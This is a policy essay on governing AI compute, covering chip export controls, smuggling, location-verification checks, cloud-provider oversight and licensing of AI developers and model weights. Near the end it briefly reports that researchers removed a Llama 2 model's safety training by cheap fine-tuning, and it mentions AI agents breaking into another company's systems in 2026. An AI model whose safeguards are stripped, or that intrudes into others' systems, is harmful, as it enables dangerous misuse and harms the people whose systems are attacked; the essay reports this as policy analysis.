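Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the circuits of advanced AI chips using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to produce about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, by a common estimate from 2023. AI chips also need very fast memory next to the processor. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. Nvidia, in California, designs AI chips and pays TSMC to make them. Its chips provide well over half of the world's AI computing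 power. Google and Amazon design most of the rest, largely for their own data centres.

After that, the number of companies involved grows quickly. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The six tests therefore give different results before and after the first sale.

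| Test | Making and first selling a chip | After the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Most activity passes it | Yes, for the most capable models | No, because owners can resell chips or rent them out |
| Few hands hold it | Yes | No |
| Violations are visible | Usually, from orders and shipping records | Poorly |
| Someone can refuse service | Yes | Only with a control built into the chip |
| The regulator has lawful authority | Yes for the United States, though less securely over ASML | Depends on where the chip is |
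| The harm arises there | No, although the ability to train a dangerous model does | No, it usually comes from how someone uses a model |

American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can control what TSMC makes for Nvidia. It has less direct power over ASML and has mostly relied on persuading the Dutch government.

Before their first sale, AI chips work about as well as any control point in the history of communications. Control is harder afterward because a chip leaves the factory and may change hands several times, whereas an undersea cable stays where it was landed.

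### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused applications. The rule covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor as a banned chip but slower connections to other chips.

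BIS dropped the connection test a year later, so the new rule covered the A800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had plenty of fast memory, so it ran trained models well. Nvidia got around both rules legally, and redesigning a chip cost it far less than losing the Chinese market would have.

In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued a much broader rule that required licences for most of the world and limited how many chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. It had also stopped H20 sales to China in April, but it reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip,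 in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

H200 sales have not gone as Nvidia or Washington planned, partly because China has its own controls. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although Washington still considers applications case by case.

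### Selling a safety licence

A payment does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army. The government should refuse a sale that is too dangerous, whatever the price, and should not charge a company for permission to make one that is safe enough. The revenue share also gives the government a reason to approve doubtful sales. On a $10 billion order, a 25 percent share is $2.5 billion, which the government loses if its security officials reject the sale.

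The deal also makes later refusals harder to justify. A company can reasonably ask why Washington would refuse 30 percent for a chip it had allowed for 25, and the Dutch government can ask why ASML should give up sales for security while Washington profits from Nvidia's.

Spectrum auctions raise money too, but the government has already decided that someone can safely use the frequency, and the auction only determines who gets it. With chips, the main question is whether anyone in China should have them, and the size of the payment doesn't help answer that.

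There are also legal problems, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration tried to avoid these problems by routing the chips through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and charging a 25 percent import tariff. This made the payment look more lawful but left the government with the same financial interest.

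Supporters' best argument for the sales is that Chinese companies will keep using American chips if they can buy them, which gives the United States influence and takes customers from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that this does not seem to be working. The H200 helps Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, but China is still pushing to build its own chips.

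### Smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

The true figure could be very different. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of the trade remains hidden. Suppose the known schemes involved 100,000 chips. The total would be 200,000 if half of the smuggling is hidden, and a million if 90 percent is.

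Often, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how chips probably reached China, including through university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

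In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and that the smuggling happened among its customers' customers' customers.

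Huang also described Nvidia's attempt to check on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), chips often stayed in boxes at data centres for weeks or months, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then banned sales to the company. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

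Relying on Nvidia to police its customers is a weak form of enforcement. Nvidia can stop selling to a suspicious customer, but it can't search the customer's warehouse or take back chips it has already sold. It also loses a large buyer whenever it ends sales to one. Huang acknowledged that he had not told Nvidia's board about a personal relationship with a top Megaspeed executive, although he said he never gave her sensitive information.

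BIS has more legal power but too few people to follow chips around the world. It relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional inspections abroad. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Tracking can expose a smuggling ring, but it would be hard to do for hundreds of thousands of chips, and smugglers can look for the devices.

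### What location checks can find

CSET's 2026 study looked at five ways for a company to show that its chips are where they should be: inspections in person, by mail or by video; inventory software; and electronic location systems. The study evaluated whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a type of electronic check, met all four standards.

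In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which proves its identity with a secret key and replies. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China.

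A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but tampering with the network can't make it seem closer. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, or take over the software that uses the key, and answer from a computer near the server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smugglers, who would need to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

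CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods it approved, physical inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up, for instance when a chip fails to reply to a ping.

The system would also be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates that the software update could cost less than $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's sales.

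Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET also found serious limitations in ping-based checks. Two difficulties follow from how the method works. Hanoi is within 150 kilometres of the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer within about one millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays can easily be longer than that. A chip that is switched off cannot answer at all, so the check cannot show whether it is on its way to China or in a box in a warehouse, like many of Megaspeed's.

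The biggest limitation of location checks is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would pass the same check whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A chip in Virginia would also pass if its owner were using it to train a model to carry out cyberattacks.

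Chinese companies already rent many chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's use of foreign cloud services in 2026 at the equivalent of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The smuggling estimate counts several kinds of chip, so the figures are not directly comparable, but renting appears to be at least as important as smuggling. Location checks could make renting more attractive, since the rented chips never have to move.

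### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties proposed a matching bill in the House. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of that version becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sold abroad, so that it could tell whether someone had illegally diverted them. The department could choose pings, regular inspections or another method. It would also have to make companies report any chips whose location they could not confirm and any signs of tampering.

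The original bill allowed 180 days instead of a year. The department would have up to two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so improved checks might not arrive until four years after the law passed. Nvidia could release several generations of chips in that time. Rehman, who has no legal background, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. The objection is sensible, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones.

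The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

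Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster, however. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. The US government could then audit the records. This is useful progress, but CSET found that inventory tools as a group were not secure enough to count as proof.

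As of 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills would go into the defence bill with it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

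### Controls built into the chip

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules themselves. For instance, a chip could count its calculations and stop when it reached a permitted total. It would then need a new authorisation, much as a radio station needs to renew its licence. The government would get back the power to refuse service after a chip is sold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-based methods of overseeing AI as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rated counting calculations on the chip as requiring research and development, and nobody had a working prototype. It rated methods based on records that cloud companies already keep for billing as currently deployable.

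Ansari compares three designs for the counter. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which can shut down part of it. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 percent. Someone trying to disable the control would have to defeat many blocks, but each is physically exposed.

A second design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down. The third and cheapest design uses performance counters that the H100 already has. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's software, so they would mainly suit companies that intend to cooperate.

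Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Even if companies started now, the controls might not be widespread until the early to mid-2030s. By then TSMC may be less dominant, which would make it harder to ensure that every advanced chip had them.

Nvidia's main objection is that built-in controls make chips less secure. Its position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over claims that H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts, and Nvidia denied them.

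This objection is strong against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole the means of operating it could shut down everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks. Salt Typhoon's theft of wiretap information showed that foreign hackers target systems that companies maintain for the government. The objection is much weaker against a ping, which only requests a chip's identity and does not reveal what the chip is working on.

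The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, and a future law could require one.

Nvidia also worries that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to the U.S. government, however harmless the report, and that some could buy from Huawei instead. How much this matters depends on how good Huawei's chips are.

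### Huawei as a substitute

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the main obstacle.

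Production figures support the same conclusion as the single site, which could be unrepresentative. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are slower. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two differences in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and calculate that Huawei produces about 25 times less total computing power. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls limit what it most needs to grow.

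Those controls include the ban on selling ASML's most advanced machines to China. Stopping Nvidia's sales reduces the number of chips China has now, but restricting the machines makes it harder for China to make its own replacements. The restriction on machines may therefore matter more in the long run, and it depends on the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States.

Chinese companies can still run AI models on Huawei's chips. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had failed to train a new model on them and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's latest chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the technology news site TechNode. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a control that still slows the training of new Chinese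 models may do little to stop Chinese companies from offering existing ones.

### Comparison with the alternator

Like today's export controls on AI chips, the U.S. Navy's move to stop the sale of General Electric's alternator in 1919 used an American company's lead in one machine to hold back a foreign rival. In both cases the manufacturer had to give up valuable sales. But no law authorized the Navy to stop the sale, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a statute and published rules. Nvidia can at least find out what it may sell, although the rules for China have changed several times since 2022.

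Enforcement was far easier in 1919 because Marconi wanted only 24 huge alternators, whereas Nvidia sells millions of chips small enough to hide among other goods. An alternator also had one main use, sending radio signals over long distances, so the Navy learned most of what it needed from knowing who owned it. The same AI chip can help design a medicine and a weapon, even on the same day, so knowing who owns it is less informative.

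Short-wave radio soon replaced the alternator. No comparable replacement for ASML's machines is on the market, so chips may remain a control point for longer. But developers are learning to get the same results from fewer chips, much as short-wave radio needed far less power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement in algorithms at around 400 percent a year, which means that the same result takes a fifth of the computing power a year later. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 2,000 in one year, 400 in two and 80 in three.

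Eighty chips would be much easier to smuggle than 10,000 and much harder for a regulator to notice. But the improvements that reduce the number of chips needed also help the companies with the most chips, which can then train still better models. Export controls could therefore keep Chinese developers behind the American leaders for years without keeping any particular dangerous ability out of their reach for long.

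## Can cloud providers and data centres enforce rules on AI?

Cloud providers keep the chips they rent out in their own buildings and can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a company that sells a chip loses most of its control over it. Cloud providers also deal with every customer regularly, because they have to send bills.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and drew on six interviews with providers. It found that providers know a lot about who is using their chips and how heavily, but normally little about what the chips are computing.

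| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use, traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
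| Code, training data, model settings | Normally not | No need to |

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' files except as needed to keep the system running or comply with the law. Few companies would store trade secrets with a provider that read them.

The bill alone sets a limit on what a customer could have trained. If a customer rents *N* chips with a top speed of *s* calculations a second for *t* seconds, and uses a fraction *u* of that speed, the total is

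*C* = *N* × *s* × *t* × *u*.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of top speed, the chips would do about 10²⁵ calculations in total. Even at full speed they would do only 2.6 × 10²⁵, so the customer cannot have done a training run of 10²⁶ calculations on those chips that month. But the provider does not know whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones, or rented more chips elsewhere.

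A provider has to look for patterns in chip activity and network traffic to tell different uses apart. A very large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software that uses measurements of these patterns to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, but mostly on jobs they had run themselves.

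Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs and should report 10 of them to the government. Software that is right 95 percent of the time would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about 50 others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The provider would need to ask customers to explain flagged jobs before reporting them, as banks do with suspicious payments.

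### Four tasks for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments give cloud providers four tasks, starting with security. Locks, guards and firewalls help protect model weights from theft, but the usual measures would probably not stop hackers backed by a foreign government. Keeping records is the easiest task because providers already have most of the information. If a model caused harm, investigators could use the records to find out who trained it.

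Providers would also verify customers' identities and their claims about how much computing they did and for what purpose. A provider cannot check which data a customer used without reading the customer's files. Many newer chips have a sealed area that might let a customer prove one such fact while keeping the rest secret, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

The last task is enforcement. A provider could, for example, refuse to rent out enough chips for a very large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. The provider can easily close an account, but stopping one particular model is much harder because the provider does not normally know which models its customers are running.

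Enforcing rules through cloud providers and data centres works best for training the most advanced models, since few companies can afford to do it and thorough checks would burden only them. It works less well once a model is finished. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that finished models answer huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs, and that monitoring each request intrudes much more on users' privacy than monitoring training does. People can also run open-weight models outside the big clouds.

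### Customer-identity checks

Banks have to know who their customers are, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that trained very large models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

A committee that advises the president on telecommunications security had already criticised the idea of checking all foreign customers. It thought the checks would do little against hackers, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. The proposal also left out American customers, although a dangerous model could just as easily come from one of them. Heim and colleagues suggested checking both domestic and foreign customers, but only those renting enough chips to train a frontier model. This would have covered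 the main risk with far fewer checks.

The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government has since reintroduced customer checks through export controls. For example, the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China covers the buyer's procedures for preventing unauthorised remote access to the chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

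### Why export law missed rented chips

Export law traditionally applied to goods, software and technical information that crossed a border. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). More generally, BIS held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

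A Chinese company that needed a licence to import 1,000 advanced chips could rent the same chips in Malaysia without one, and renting them is almost as good as owning them for training a model.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

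A data centre that later starts serving such a company also needs a licence, even if it obtained the chips lawfully. A data centre that was already serving one has 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether they have any indirect Chinese ownership.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made.

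The limit on computing power is 12 million points on a US government scale of chip performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ calculations and about a century to reach the 10²⁷ used to train today's leading models. The limit therefore prevents frontier training at a single site without affecting small customers.

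A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres. This would be difficult for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts linked data centres together. It would be easier for running a finished model, since each site can answer users separately. But Chinese companies' estimated use of foreign clouds in 2026 equals about a million H100s, which would take more than 1,300 separate sites, so they could not easily hide most of it by spreading it out.

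They may have more success with the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. The same chips could run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider that cannot see its customers' code could easily miss the change. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the exemption comes with reporting and investigation duties, but these still depend heavily on what the customer tells the provider.

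BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, relying on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

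There was a reasonable case for speed, because months of warning would have given Chinese companies time to sign long contracts. But providers know better than the Treasury how data centres share work and how easily a customer could misuse the exemption. They have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Existing data centres need licences by 17 February, which leaves BIS about four weeks to fix any mistakes.

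The rule applies when chips leave the United States, or when chips already abroad are transferred to someone else or put to a new use. It therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia, although the abandoned identity checks would have applied to that company.

Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* could close this gap by extending export law to remote access. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that foreign entities would need a licence to use controlled technology through a cloud network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and in August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access.

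### Parler and Unit 8200

Cloud providers already cut off customers under their own contracts. In January 2021, a few days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters. Amazon said that over several weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way to remove such posts.

Parler sued, arguing that Amazon had broken their contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem, and had treated it more harshly than Twitter. Amazon replied that Parler had broken the contract first and that Amazon did not host Twitter's main service. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the account. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

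Amazon could read the posts because Parler published them. Microsoft had a harder problem in 2025. In May, it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

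Microsoft then opened a second review and in September withdrew some storage and AI services from the unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's files. The company's own business records supported parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. An Israeli official said the decision did not harm the military's operations. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

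Microsoft therefore had enough information to act without reading any files, but it didn't know what to look for until journalists with inside sources told it. A regulator that relied on providers would have the same problem if a customer gave a false description of its work. In both cases the customer could also look for another provider, so a ban by one provider is much weaker than a rule that covers them all.

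### Comparison with telephone carriers

A telephone company's records list who called whom and for how long, much as a cloud bill lists chips and hours. Governments can also make both kinds of company refuse customers, as the FCC does with robocalls. Some of this should be easier for cloud providers than for telephone companies, because only a few cloud providers can host the largest training runs, and a run can last for months, which leaves more time to investigate than a one-minute robocall does.

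A bigger difference is how much authorities can learn from customers' content. Carriers must make wiretaps possible, but cloud providers have no similar duty to make a customer's training run visible. Even if they did, authorities would find a file of model weights harder to understand than a recorded call, because the weights reveal little about what the model can do until someone tests it.

Telephone companies must accept all customers, while cloud providers can largely choose theirs. Amazon could drop Parler over its users' posts, but a telephone company could not have cut off Parler's office for the same reason. This freedom lets a cloud provider act quickly against a dangerous customer. It also tempts officials to pressure the provider into dropping people they want to silence, unless the law forbids the provider from discriminating among customers.

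### Providers that own or fund the developers

Cloud providers often have a very large financial interest in AI developers, whereas telephone companies rarely had one in what their customers said. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

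In a hypothetical example, a provider owns a fifth of a developer worth $500 billion. If suspending the developer's account would cut the developer's value by 10 percent, the provider would lose $10 billion on its shares, plus the developer's rent. If the provider had a 50 percent chance of being caught ignoring a violation, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion before suspension made financial sense.

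This conflict affects some of the four tasks more than others. A provider that has invested in a developer wants to protect the developer's weights from theft and needs accurate records to bill it correctly. It has much less reason to question the developer's claims or cut off its service. A provider that trains its own models is tempted to look too closely at rivals' records, which could show how large their next models will be.

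Google also trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider checks on it. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. That is sensible, but it requires one part of a company to report on another and, if necessary, shut it down.

For these companies, a government needs information that does not depend on a provider's goodwill. Biden's order required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity, whether they rented it out or used it themselves. The threshold was 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ each. That requirement ended with the order. It would have shown officials where the largest machines were, but they would still have had to deal directly with the developer to learn what it was training on them.

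## Can governments license AI developers and control model weights?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke the licence of a developer that ignored safety standards. A company would have to tell officials what it was training before it got permission, so they would no longer have to guess from a cloud provider's bills.

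### Altman's proposal and Wheeler's objections

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are good candidates for licensing. There are few of them, and their largest training runs are expensive and hard to hide. Most of these companies keep their model weights on computers they control and sell access to the model, so they can switch it off for everyone. The harms people fear most, such as a biological attack, would also be too large for any company to pay for afterwards, which is a good reason to check a model in advance.

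Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, opposed licensing large AI developers in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He had been responsible for more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Besides preventing interference, broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. Wheeler thought the licences ended up protecting the companies that held them, and that those companies' economic power brought them political power. He expected licences for large AI developers to have the same effect.

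Wheeler also thought licensing would miss much of the technology. While he was at the FCC, it shut down an unlicensed "pirate" radio station that was just a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He predicted "pirate AI" as well, because anyone could already download an open-weight model and modify it.

He wanted a new agency to set standards for the effects of AI and apply them to every provider. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the signal but did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy.

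Wheeler's first objection is weaker for AI than for radio. A broadcast licence is valuable largely because only one station in an area can use each frequency, so licensing one company excludes the others. An AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests, much as governments license pilots.

Developers would still try to influence the tests. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already in Congress and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the stricter rules that David Sacks called regulatory capture. The leaked draft suggests that weak rules are at least as dangerous as rules that keep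 competitors out.

Copied model weights are, if anything, harder to police than pirate radio. An illegal station is usually weaker than a licensed one and the FCC can trace its signal to the transmitter, whereas a copied model works as well as the original and emits no signal to trace.

### What has changed since 2024

Altman changed his mind about licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous.

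Open-weight models have also improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best ones were about a year behind the best closed models, and a year later it estimated the average gap at about three months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons rely heavily on standard tests, which developers can prepare for, so the gap in everyday work may be larger.

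Licensing frontier developers could therefore give others some time to prepare. Suppose that a new model can find serious flaws in banking software, and open-weight models can do the same six months later. An agency could make the developer give banks access first, giving them six months to fix the flaws. The agency could not stop a Chinese company from releasing one of the open-weight models, just as the Federal Radio Commission could not close John Brinkley's station in Mexico.

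Altman's original plan covered only AI above a certain scale, and scale has become harder to define. A developer can make up for less training by using more computing power when the model answers a question, for instance by having it try many times and choosing the best result. In Ansari's example, this cuts the training needed for a particular ability from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁴. A licensing threshold of 10²⁵ would miss the model trained with 10²⁴, so an agency would also need to test what models can do.

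Wheeler was more concerned about fraud and discrimination than about what he called the hypothetical apocalypse. His view was reasonable in early 2024, but it became much harder to defend after AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The case for special rules for the largest developers is now stronger, although Wheeler's standards for everyone else would still be useful.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

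A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte. The file fits on a cheap portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit a second. Running the model takes about eight Nvidia H200 chips, which people can rent by the hour.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete or change their copies. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it when asked, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it with thousands of others.

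In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

A developer cannot rely on the model's built-in restrictions either. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Ansari found that controls outside the model, on the platform that runs it, can still work after fine-tuning. These controls don't apply when someone runs the model on their own computer.

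Most open-weight models are not very dangerous, and they let universities and small companies do work they could not otherwise afford. But a regulator cannot undo an open release that it should have stopped, though it can lift a mistaken delay a month later. It should therefore ask for stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a developer offers the same model through its own website.

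### Export controls on models

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on chip exports also contained the first US export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. This was sensible, because guarding a model achieves little if a foreign army can download an equally capable one for free. But a developer could legally publish weights even if it would have needed a licence to send them privately to a single company from a country that was not a close ally. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule, including the control on weights, in May 2025.

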